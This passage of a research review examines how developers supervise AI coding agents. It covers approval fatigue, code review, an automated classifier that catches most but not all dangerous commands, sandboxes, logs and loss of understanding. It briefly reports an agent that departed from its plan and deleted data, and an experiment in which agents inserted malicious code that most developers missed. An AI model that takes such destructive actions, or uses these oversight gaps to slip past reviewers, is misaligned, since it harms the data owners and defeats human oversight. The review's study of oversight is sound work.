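Wu and colleagues asked each respondent about both reviewing code and approving agents' actions, so they could compare the two habits in the same person. Respondents rated how often they approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The share who often did so for a given type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

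About half the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. The difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42), but the interval is wide enough that careful code reviewers might be considerably more careful about actions than the other respondents.

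Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines changed, were less likely to approve without scrutiny four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

In 48 of the 77 combinations of development activity and action type, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions more freely. Wu and colleagues found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access, in any of the 110 combinations they tested.

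Developers who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more cautious. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The odds ratio was 3.02 (confidence interval 1.46 to 6.38), and 2.76 after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. Developers who approve freely may see more go wrong, and a password left in generated code was enough to count as a concerning practice, so the result doesn't mean that hearing about accidents makes people careless.

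These answers come from volunteers recalling their past month, and 64% of them lived in the United States. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after strict screening for careless and fake responses. A minimum completion time alone removed 251, probably including some from honest people who answered quickly. It is reassuring that the main results were similar in direction for the paid panel and the social media recruits, but the survey can't establish what share of all developers behave this way.

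Approving something without a close look can also be sensible. The rule for when checking is worth the effort gives a developer no reason to study the tenth request to run the same harmless test. A developer who approves web searches without a close look but reads everything else would still count towards the 64%. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask about allowlists, which are lists of actions a developer has approved in advance.

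Developers seem to distinguish between agents' requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. They were comfortable with limited, low-risk access and stricter about sensitive data and destructive commands. But trust and time pressure also affected how closely they looked. After dozens of approvals, a developer may approve the next request out of considered preference or only fatigue, and the agent's records look the same in both cases.

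### What usage records add

Anthropic can observe some of this behavior directly because it makes Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. In its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

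Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when it needs redirecting. This is plausible, and 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. But watching for a wrong approach is different from watching for dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Even an attentive user would have struggled to interrupt the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

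The comparison also doesn't separate changes in users' behavior over time from existing differences between users. It covers only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start. Some newcomers may have kept approving actions manually only because that was the default setting.

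Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't measure whether users would notice a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

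The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk, so they probably cared less than the hydrologist would about her only copy of the March readings. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. But low stakes don't explain why the testers did worse after more requests, a decline that research on automation complacency would predict.

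### Whether agents make code reviewers less careful

Reviewers may also become less careful with agents' code over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over seven months in 2025, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last.

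Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers see many acceptable changes from agents and gradually inspect them less closely. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust better code would have approved more of it but inspected it as closely as before.

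However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect code, because a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong may leave none. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved. If the code did improve, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less.

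In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, using 11 measures of coding, testing and review. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same changes occurred among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity.

The method behind this comparison is called *difference-in-differences*. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

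effect = (after − before, with agents) − (after − before, without agents)

Some invented approval rates show how it works.

| Developers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In repositories that adopt agents | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| In repositories without agents | 58% | 67% | +9 points |
| Estimated effect of agents | | | +1 point |

The second group suggests that 9 of the 10 points of change would have happened without agents, perhaps because projects everywhere were under pressure to release faster. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 10 to agents. Comparing the two groups doesn't require them to start at the same level, but it does assume that both would have changed by the same amount without agents.

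Awan found no drop in developers' effort due to agents either. The amount of coding work stayed stable, and all three measures of testing improved a little. The one large effect was on pull request descriptions, which became 76.8% longer. This is evidence that people who work with agents don't stop making an effort, but it isn't conclusive, because agents readily write tests and long descriptions, so both can increase without extra human work.

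Developers in the comparison group, whose repositories had no openly participating agents, may still have used AI. They could have used a chat assistant, or run an agent on their own computer and submitted the code under their own name. If many did, AI could have made reviews more permissive in both groups, and the subtraction would have removed that effect. Awan's result is therefore better evidence about the arrival of agents in a repository than about AI in general.

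Awan's study provides better evidence on whether agents caused the general loosening of review, because Yu and colleagues had no repositories without agents for comparison. Yu and colleagues provide better evidence that reviewers came to treat agents' pull requests more favorably than people's. Both claims could be true. Neither study counted the faults that reviewers missed, so neither can establish that people relied on agents too much.

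Whether humans review a pull request may depend more on how many its contributor submits than on whether AI helped write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes 2,135 public repositories belonging to AI developers and larger organizations with AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very prolific contributors must account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in bulk.

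### When agents review agents' code

Teams with too much code to read may hand some of the reviewing to AI. In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code the same agents had written. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that the survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe and that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. CodeRabbit benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers are overwhelmed and that agents' code needs a separate reviewer.

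In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so in many organizations agents' reviews must be in addition to human ones. It is less clear how thorough the human reviews are. Of the respondents, 58% said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

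A second agent can be a cheap extra check, but it may share the first agent's blind spots and miss the same faults. In one survey, 74% of respondents said that a person in their organization always or usually verifies the problems an AI reviewer reports. This catches false alarms but not the faults that the AI reviewer failed to report, which are the ones that reach the river group's data.

Only 22% of respondents said their organization tracked defects that got past review, so few organizations could tell whether their review arrangement works. CodeRabbit tracks these defects and bases the amount of checking on them. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review, but that engineers who release risky changes without requesting it have to send their work to a human reviewer until their record improves.

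### Asking less often, at better moments

If people pay less attention the more often an agent asks for approval, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. *Milestone check-ins* have the agent stop at a few important points, such as after making a plan, instead of before each command. In the import fix, the agent might propose to "remove rows that contain −999". The hydrologist can reject that proposal in seconds without reading any code.

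Developers seem to like reviewing an agent's work at milestones. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at milestones. They also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. These preferences don't show that people catch more mistakes this way, but Anthropic's usage data are weak evidence that they might. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans and only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They are therefore not accepting plans out of habit, though some of that gap must arise because plans give people more to disagree with.

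A good plan doesn't guarantee safe actions, since an agent may depart from the plan when it meets an obstacle, as PocketOS's agent did. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted agents to stop and check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to do so when instructions were ambiguous. These check-ins work only if the agent, or the harness around it, can recognize when one is needed.

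Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, an experimental coding agent that learns when to ask the developer before acting. The developer can set hard constraints, such as never changing a certain folder, which the program enforces regardless of what the language model proposes. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Hedwig then either goes ahead silently, goes ahead and mentions the action in a summary line, or stops to ask. For example, it asks less often about a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more often about an important file after three refusals.

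Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with simulated developers. A language model judged that a cautious developer would need to be asked about four of the 11 changes. Hedwig asked about those four and two others. Claude Code, which was given the cautious developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, the language model judged that no questions were necessary. Claude Code asked none and Hedwig asked four. The test is far too small to establish which is better.

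Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because tired developers approve requests too. In the Hedwig test, a history with at least 90% approvals marked a developer as wanting fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests on average, so most of them would probably meet that threshold, including many who had stopped reading the requests. Asking those who had stopped reading less often may save them effort without making them less safe, since they were catching few problems. But the agent would be adapting to their inattention rather than their judgment, and their protection would then come mostly from Hedwig's hard constraints.

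### Making people slow down

Another approach, deliberate friction, makes risky approvals take more effort. For example, a developer might have to type a database's name before the agent can delete it. Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, similar measures for code review: rotating reviewers, sending long runs of approvals to a second person, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects found later.

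Friction can backfire if it applies to every action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* concludes that too many uninformative requests drive people to allow everything, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. It makes more sense to reserve friction for irreversible actions, which seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, or about one in 125. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the actions and saw each one without the full context. Still, a developer is much more likely to think hard about one request in 125 than about all of them.

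Paying attention may not be enough to catch dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five of them early in their sessions, before repeated requests had tired them.

### Depending less on attention

The remaining remedies work even if nobody is paying attention when the agent acts. One is an automated check on each action. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate classifier allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands that the testers had mostly approved. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans since August 14, 2026.

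The classifier missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, far fewer than the 86% that testers missed, but it would still be inadequate as the only remaining protection for irreplaceable data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier may also lack the information needed to recognize that an ordinary command is dangerous, such as that a folder called "old" holds the only raw files from 2019.

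Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Two-thirds of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability, such as agents that get the work right and check it. But 59% asked for at least one of three other qualities, which Wu and colleagues name after one respondent's wish for autonomy that is "bounded, observable and reversible":

- *Bounded* agents have limits on what they can access and do (34% of answers).
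- *Observable* agents show what they are doing and why (35%).
- *Reversible* agents leave a way to undo their mistakes (19%).

Limits are the most dependable of the three because they can prevent harm even when no one notices the attempt. The river group could run its agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that contains a copy of the March files and no server password. The agent could then try any import fix without touching the live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

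People also write imperfect limits. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than having a person approve each action or an AI model review it. Even so, participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Removing a whole category of access, such as by keeping passwords out of the sandbox, avoids some of this difficulty because nobody has to foresee each way an agent might misuse that access.

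Logs help people find out afterwards what an agent did. If the water levels have gaps, a record of every command can show whether the agent touched the raw files. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited agents' actions, although 63% required approval or warnings before risky ones. That looks like the wrong balance, given how little attention people give to approvals and how easily a computer can keep a log. A log can't prevent the first mistake, though, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives reason to expect that people will consult it only when something seems wrong. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for the study, 12 of them at one large technology company, aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. For instance, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

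The same developers did much of their supervising before the agent started, by setting limits and planning the work with it. They also watched it work and reviewed the results. Preparing for *rollback*, or restoring an earlier state, belongs to the early stage. The river group has to make a backup before the agent runs and store it where the agent can't delete it.

A backup can restore deleted rows, but it can't make a leaked password secret again or recall an email. For actions that can't be undone, the group would have to rely on limits or on a person who reads the request before approving it.

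## Situation awareness and understanding of the code

Someone who reads an agent's request before approving it still needs the knowledge to judge it, such as what is in the folder the agent wants to empty. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators call this kind of knowledge *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. For a developer whose agent is fixing the import script, each level means being able to answer a few questions.

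| Level | Questions the developer should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Perceiving | Which files has the agent changed so far? Is it running the script on the live database or on a copy? Is it still working, or is it waiting for an answer? |
| Understanding | Why is it editing the code that reads dates, when the fault was in the temperatures? Does a failing test mean that the fix is wrong or that the test is out of date? |
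| Projecting | What will it do next? If the change goes in tonight, what will the 2 a.m. import do to the water levels? |

A person can manage one level and fail at the next. Suppose the agent reports that 37 tests passed and that it skipped one. The developer sees the message but doesn't realize that the skipped test covers missing readings, and so doesn't expect the import to lose any rows.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

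People who supervise an automated system often struggle to take over when it fails, because they haven't followed the work closely enough to know its current state. Endsley and Kiris demonstrated this *out-of-the-loop problem* in 1995, in the experiment behind the five-level autonomy scale. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, either unaided or with an expert system at one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the system decided everything itself.

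When the expert system failed, people who had been working under full automation took longer to decide what to do than people who had worked by hand. They also had lower situation awareness. They knew the basic facts of the journey about as well as the others did, but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. The loss of awareness was smaller among people who kept more control. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working through a problem to passively watching a computer do it.

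If programming works the same way, showing developers more information won't be enough. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that inserted malicious code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the code.

Unlike a driver, a developer can usually stop the agent and spend an hour reading the code before taking over. Being out of the loop therefore mostly causes delay, unless the agent can do immediate damage.

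### Watching one agent, and several

Developers don't try to watch everything an agent does. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using their usual agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised the work. The developers distinguished monitoring, when they followed the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes, from waiting, when they planned another task or did something unrelated; one said they might watch YouTube.

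Waiting means giving up situation awareness for a while, which is often sensible if the agent can't do harm in the meantime. The developer can recover some of it by reviewing the finished work. One of the 19 explained that a plan can't capture everything they intend, so the agent fills some gaps with guesses that they can see only at review.

Park and colleagues also analyzed 102 Reddit threads, mostly from forums about two coding agents. Developers in these threads said it took effort to understand what their agents produced. Some read the code and talked with the model as it worked, and some still wrote the difficult architectural parts themselves. One gave the agent pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, partly to make sure they knew the design. The researchers picked the threads with the most material on supervision, so these developers probably think about supervision more than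 most.

Each extra agent gives developers another set of questions to keep track of. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their own research organization who regularly ran several agents at once, most commonly three. These developers failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, lost track of which session was building which feature, and had trouble resuming work after an interruption.

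The researchers built ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a log of each agent's work and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did comparable sets of short tasks with and without it. With ParallelPilot, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at peak, and rated their situation awareness higher. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

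With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in control. But the result also fits Endsley's levels. A dashboard can show the developer that the import agent has stopped and is waiting. To redirect it, the developer has to understand why it proposed deleting the rows, which requires looking at the code and the data.

### Cognitive debt

Situation awareness concerns what is happening now, and much of it stops being useful when the task ends, whereas knowledge of the code has to last longer. A developer might follow every step of the import fix but be unable to explain it a year later. Another might know the import script thoroughly from having written it, but not know which file an agent is currently editing.

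The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program is both its source code and a theory in its developers' minds of what it does, how it carries out their intentions and how they could change it. Storey's *cognitive debt* (2026) uses this idea to explain why, by week seven or eight, a team of students on her entrepreneurship course couldn't make even simple changes to their product without breaking something. The students blamed *technical debt*, shortcuts in code that make it harder to change later. But when Storey talked it through with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

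In a later article, *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) defines *cognitive debt* as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software over time. No one has to understand everything, as long as the team as a whole understands enough to change the software safely. The problem is older than AI, since developers have always copied code and used libraries they didn't fully understand. Storey argues that AI makes the debt build up faster because writing code, even badly, forces people to form some idea of how it works, while accepting generated code doesn't.

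She also distinguishes *cognitive offloading*, which means delegating a specific task to a tool such as a spell-checker, from *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. A developer who decides to blank the −999 cells and has an agent write the code is offloading, while one who accepts whatever the agent does about them has surrendered the decision.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines the debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their current or future work requires. By this definition, the river group has no cognitive debt for a chart script it will run once and delete, even if nobody ever understood it. It does have a debt if nobody understands the import script, because someone will have to adapt that script when the group buys new sensors. The definition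 makes the debt easier to test for, since a colleague could ask the developer what the import script would do with a file from the new sensors.

Unlike most financial debt, a loss of understanding can go unnoticed. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 articles and other sources, mostly by practitioners, many of whom described a gap in understanding that stayed hidden while the code worked and the tests passed. People discovered it when they had to change the code or deal with a failure. One writer contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who understood the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody did. Figures like these are illustrations rather than measurements. The review also can't show how common the problem is, because it looked specifically for discussions of lost understanding.

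Some of the missing knowledge could be written down in a file. Storey calls a lack of written goals, constraints and reasons *intent debt*. A note saying "keep the row, because the water level is still valid" would help both a new colleague and the next agent. The note has to be written when the decision is made, because the code may show that the script blanks the cell but not why.

### An experiment with planted faults

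In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well people understand code they have just generated. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The three small tasks were removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant wrote one program by hand, produced one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third.

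The participants didn't know that the experiment was about understanding, so they had no special reason to study the code. Once their two programs had passed a set of tests, the experimenter planted four faults in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. The participants then had to find the faults. They also looked for five faults in a ready-made solution to the third task, which they had never seen.

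| | Self-written code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time per fault found | 37 s | 60 s | 109 s |
| Marked lines that had no planted fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

A few very slow searches inflate the average times per fault. The researchers' statistical model reduces the influence of such extremes and adjusts for experience and other differences. It estimates 33 seconds per fault in code people had written, 42 in code they had generated and 87 in unseen code. People therefore took 22% less time in written code than in generated code, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%. The advantage of generated code over unseen code is much clearer, at 52% less time (interval from about 40% to 62%). Prompting a model and working with its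 answer therefore seems to leave people with a partial understanding of the code.

Memory accounted for much of the difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. Five also said that their own earlier mistakes had taught them where to look. It is unclear how long this advantage lasts, because participants searched for the faults in the same session, and after a year a developer may have forgotten both programs.

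### Was the time saved worth it?

Writing a program by hand took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average, and producing one with the assistant took 14 minutes 31 seconds, a saving of 610 seconds. Searching the generated code for faults later took 30 seconds longer, which reduced the saving to 580 seconds. If every later inspection took an extra 30 seconds, people would have to inspect the code about 20 times before they lost all the time they had saved.

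But participants missed an average of 0.8 of the four faults in each generated program, compared with 0.46 in programs they wrote themselves. Dividing the 580 seconds saved by the difference of 0.34 gives about 28 minutes per extra missed fault. If each extra fault took longer than that to find and repair later, writing the code by hand would have taken less time overall.

Real programs that have passed their tests rarely contain four faults in a few lines, though. Suppose instead that one program in 20 contains a single fault, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and that people miss faults at the same rates as in the experiment. With the assistant, they would then miss one extra fault in about 235 programs (1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.085)) and save about 38 hours of work over those programs. The time saved is worth the extra risk for most small jobs, but not for code whose faults could waste weeks of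 the group's time, such as a script that feeds a published dataset.

These figures don't carry over to large projects. Each task involved writing a single method, a named block of code that does one job, so participants could keep all of the code in mind. In larger software, many faults come from interactions between distant parts, and reading one part doesn't reveal them. Three participants said they saw little or no difference in understanding on tasks this small but expected one to appear as the code grew.

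The assistant was also weak by current standards. For data protection reasons, Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B, on their own hardware, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In ten trials beforehand, it failed the grade task on the first attempt every time. Participants often had to correct its work, which probably taught them something about the code. A current agent would save more time on these tasks but leave the person with less to work out. The researchers point out that a better model could instead improve understanding by writing code closer to what developers expect.

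Participants could partly judge their own understanding, since those who rated their understanding of a program higher tended to find its faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood their self-written and generated code equally well. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done." People who copied more of the task description into their prompts, and kept more of the generated code, took longer to find each fault. They may have learned less by working this way, or they may have done so because they found the task hard.

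### Why other experiments partly disagree

A larger experiment found a similar, fairly small loss. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people, 14 of them professional developers, do one programming task with any AI tools they liked and one without. The median task was 84% complete with AI and 35% complete without it. Participants then answered questions about the code they had just produced, and the median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, AI lowered the chance of answering a question correctly by about 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 1 to 11).

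Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger loss. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web page for a tic-tac-toe variant. Half had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered at most five lines of generic example code at a time, so these students had to write most of the code themselves. Agent users built better pages in less time but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average agent user scored lower than nearly four in five chatbot users.

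That loss didn't stop the agent users from extending their pages. When everyone had to add new features with only the chatbot to help, the two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues think agent users benefited from better starting code but understood it less, which held them back. They report that agent users did worse once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the original page. This adjustment is hard to interpret, because the agent made their pages better in the first place. In practice, good code partly made up for poor understanding, at least for 20 minutes of work on a small game.

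Two smaller experiments found no clear loss of understanding on average. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. They worked faster with Copilot, but their scores on questions about the code barely changed. The scores should have risen because everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better, so the flat result could hide a loss.

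In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), 21 students tried to add a registration feature to an online shop with more than 200 files. Those with ChatGPT scored 0.59 out of 1 for understanding, compared with 0.62 for those without it. The researchers then sorted all the students by how much they depended on AI. Eight "AI-steered" developers, who tended to leave the planning to AI, averaged 0.36. Five of these eight had ChatGPT, and four of those five finished the task, but none of the eight could complete a similar task without help.

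The average of 0.36 is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the eight students had no AI during the experiment, so AI can't have caused their low scores. Students were also sorted partly by how well they could draw the system's structure, and those drawings counted toward the understanding score, so the low average is partly a result of how the category was defined. The finding that some people could complete a task with AI without understanding it is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the average.

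These two experiments had 15 and 21 participants, too few to reliably detect a loss of the size that Martin-Lopez and colleagues found. The type of task may also matter, because people who add a feature to a large existing system mostly have to learn code that somebody else wrote, with or without AI. In the other experiments, many or all of the questions were about code that participants would otherwise have written themselves, and AI removes the most practice in that kind of work. The five experiments together suggest that people usually understand generated code somewhat less well than code they write, and that the size of the gap depends heavily on how they work.

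Qiao and colleagues provide the best clue about which habits help. Participants with higher understanding went back to look at code after writing it 4.7 times as often as the others. Similarly, agent users in the tic-tac-toe experiment who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. However, these groups had only seven and six people, and those who accepted changes file by file already knew more about web programming. Their average score was still lower than that of the chatbot users.

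### A semester of lost understanding

Two-hour experiments can't show what happens as poorly understood code accumulates. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) followed 43 software engineering students through a semester-long course at the University of Victoria. Teams of four or five designed and built a web application, then had to extend it and fix its weaknesses in the second half of the course. The researchers used surveys and four focus groups to find out what working with AI had been like.

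Some students described letting AI make design decisions and then write code they couldn't evaluate, until they were stuck in a codebase they had created but couldn't understand. Since they couldn't fix it themselves, they depended on AI even more. They felt ashamed, frustrated and increasingly disconnected from the work. Unfamiliar technologies, deadlines they didn't control and an expectation that they would use AI all contributed to this dependence.

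Others kept or regained control of their work by having the AI take small steps they could test, editing its plans before it wrote code, and asking it to explain what it had written. Some said relaxed deadlines and a class on working with AI had given them time to learn what they were missing.

The study had no comparison group without AI, and student teams have always built systems they later struggled to understand. It also doesn't show how many students got stuck, but it does show how cognitive debt can grow. The less someone understands their code, the more they need AI to change it, and each change they can't follow leaves them understanding less.

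### Does anyone need to read the code?

Programmers once wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers now produce those instructions, and hardly anyone reads them. If AI-written code becomes like compiler output, not understanding it will matter no more than not understanding machine instructions does today. The comparison holds only if the reasons people can safely ignore a compiler's output also apply to AI-written code.

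One reason is that a programming language has fixed rules that define what nearly every valid statement means, and a compiler that produces anything else is wrong. English has no such rules, so if an agent asked to "fix the import" deletes the rows one day and blanks the cells the next, nothing defines which result is correct. Making the agent respond the same way to the same request every time wouldn't solve this, because a slightly different wording could still produce different software.

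Compilers also make mistakes, but these are unusually easy to manage. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers that people relied on every day. A compiler bug normally recurs whenever someone compiles the same code with the same version and settings. Thousands of people use that version, so one report can lead to a fix for all of them. An agent's mistake may occur in only one project and never recur in the same form. This difference could matter less as agents improve, because a very low error rate would make most checks not worth the effort, even if the remaining errors were unpredictable.

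The most important difference between compilers and agents, which better agents won't remove, is that people who ignore a compiler's output still have the source code. It states what the program will do, and they can read it, change it and compile it again. A prompt is rarely that precise. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a developer who complains that models fill ambiguity with assumptions. If the prompt doesn't mention water levels, only the generated code shows what happens to them, so reading it is like reading source code rather than machine instructions.

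People could write a specification so precise that nobody would need to read the code. It would have to state what happens to a −999, a −99, a blank cell and a duplicated time, and tests or a mathematical proof would have to confirm that the code complies. But somebody would still have to understand the specification, and that person would need to know much of what the author of the import script knows now.

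Nobody has to understand all of the code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, points out that when code merely fetches data and converts it to another format, people can try it out, guess how it works and confirm the guess with a quick look at the code. He thinks the details matter when the core of an application becomes a black box, because its developers can no longer plan new features with confidence. In the river group, somebody needs to know how the import script handles a −999, but nobody needs to study the code that draws the monthly chart, since anyone can compare the chart with the table.

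## Learning and the loss of skill

Knowing how the import script handles a −999 helps only with that script. When the river group buys new sensors, someone will have to write or check different code. That takes skill, which here means being able to read unfamiliar code, find a fault and judge a design. Most people have gained this skill by programming, the work they now hand to agents.

### Performance and skill

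A developer who finishes an import script in ten minutes with an agent has performed well. This reveals little about what they could do alone, or whether they could find the fault if the agent got it wrong. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of research on AI and learning, defines the change in a person's skill as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

K₀ is what the person can do without AI at the start, and K₁ is what they can do without AI after a period of using it, including after a delay and on new problems. The formula doesn't include the quality of their AI-assisted work during that period.

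*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had, so K₁ is lower than K₀. People can also fail to acquire a skill they would have gained through practice. Some invented scores on a debugging test taken without AI illustrate the difference.

| Developer | Score at the start | Score a year later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who writes code | 40 | 70 | Learned a lot |
| Beginner who delegates to an agent | 40 | 45 | Learned little |
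| Expert who writes code | 80 | 80 | Kept the skill |
| Expert who delegates to an agent | 80 | 65 | Deskilling |

A beginner who delegates still improves slightly and may not notice a problem, because the 25-point shortfall shows up only in a comparison with similar people who learned another way. An expert can also be a beginner at something new. The river group's developer may have written Python for ten years and still know nothing about a library for converting time zones.

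### Learning a new library with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less from unfamiliar work when AI helps with it. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly, more than half of whom had programmed for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search.

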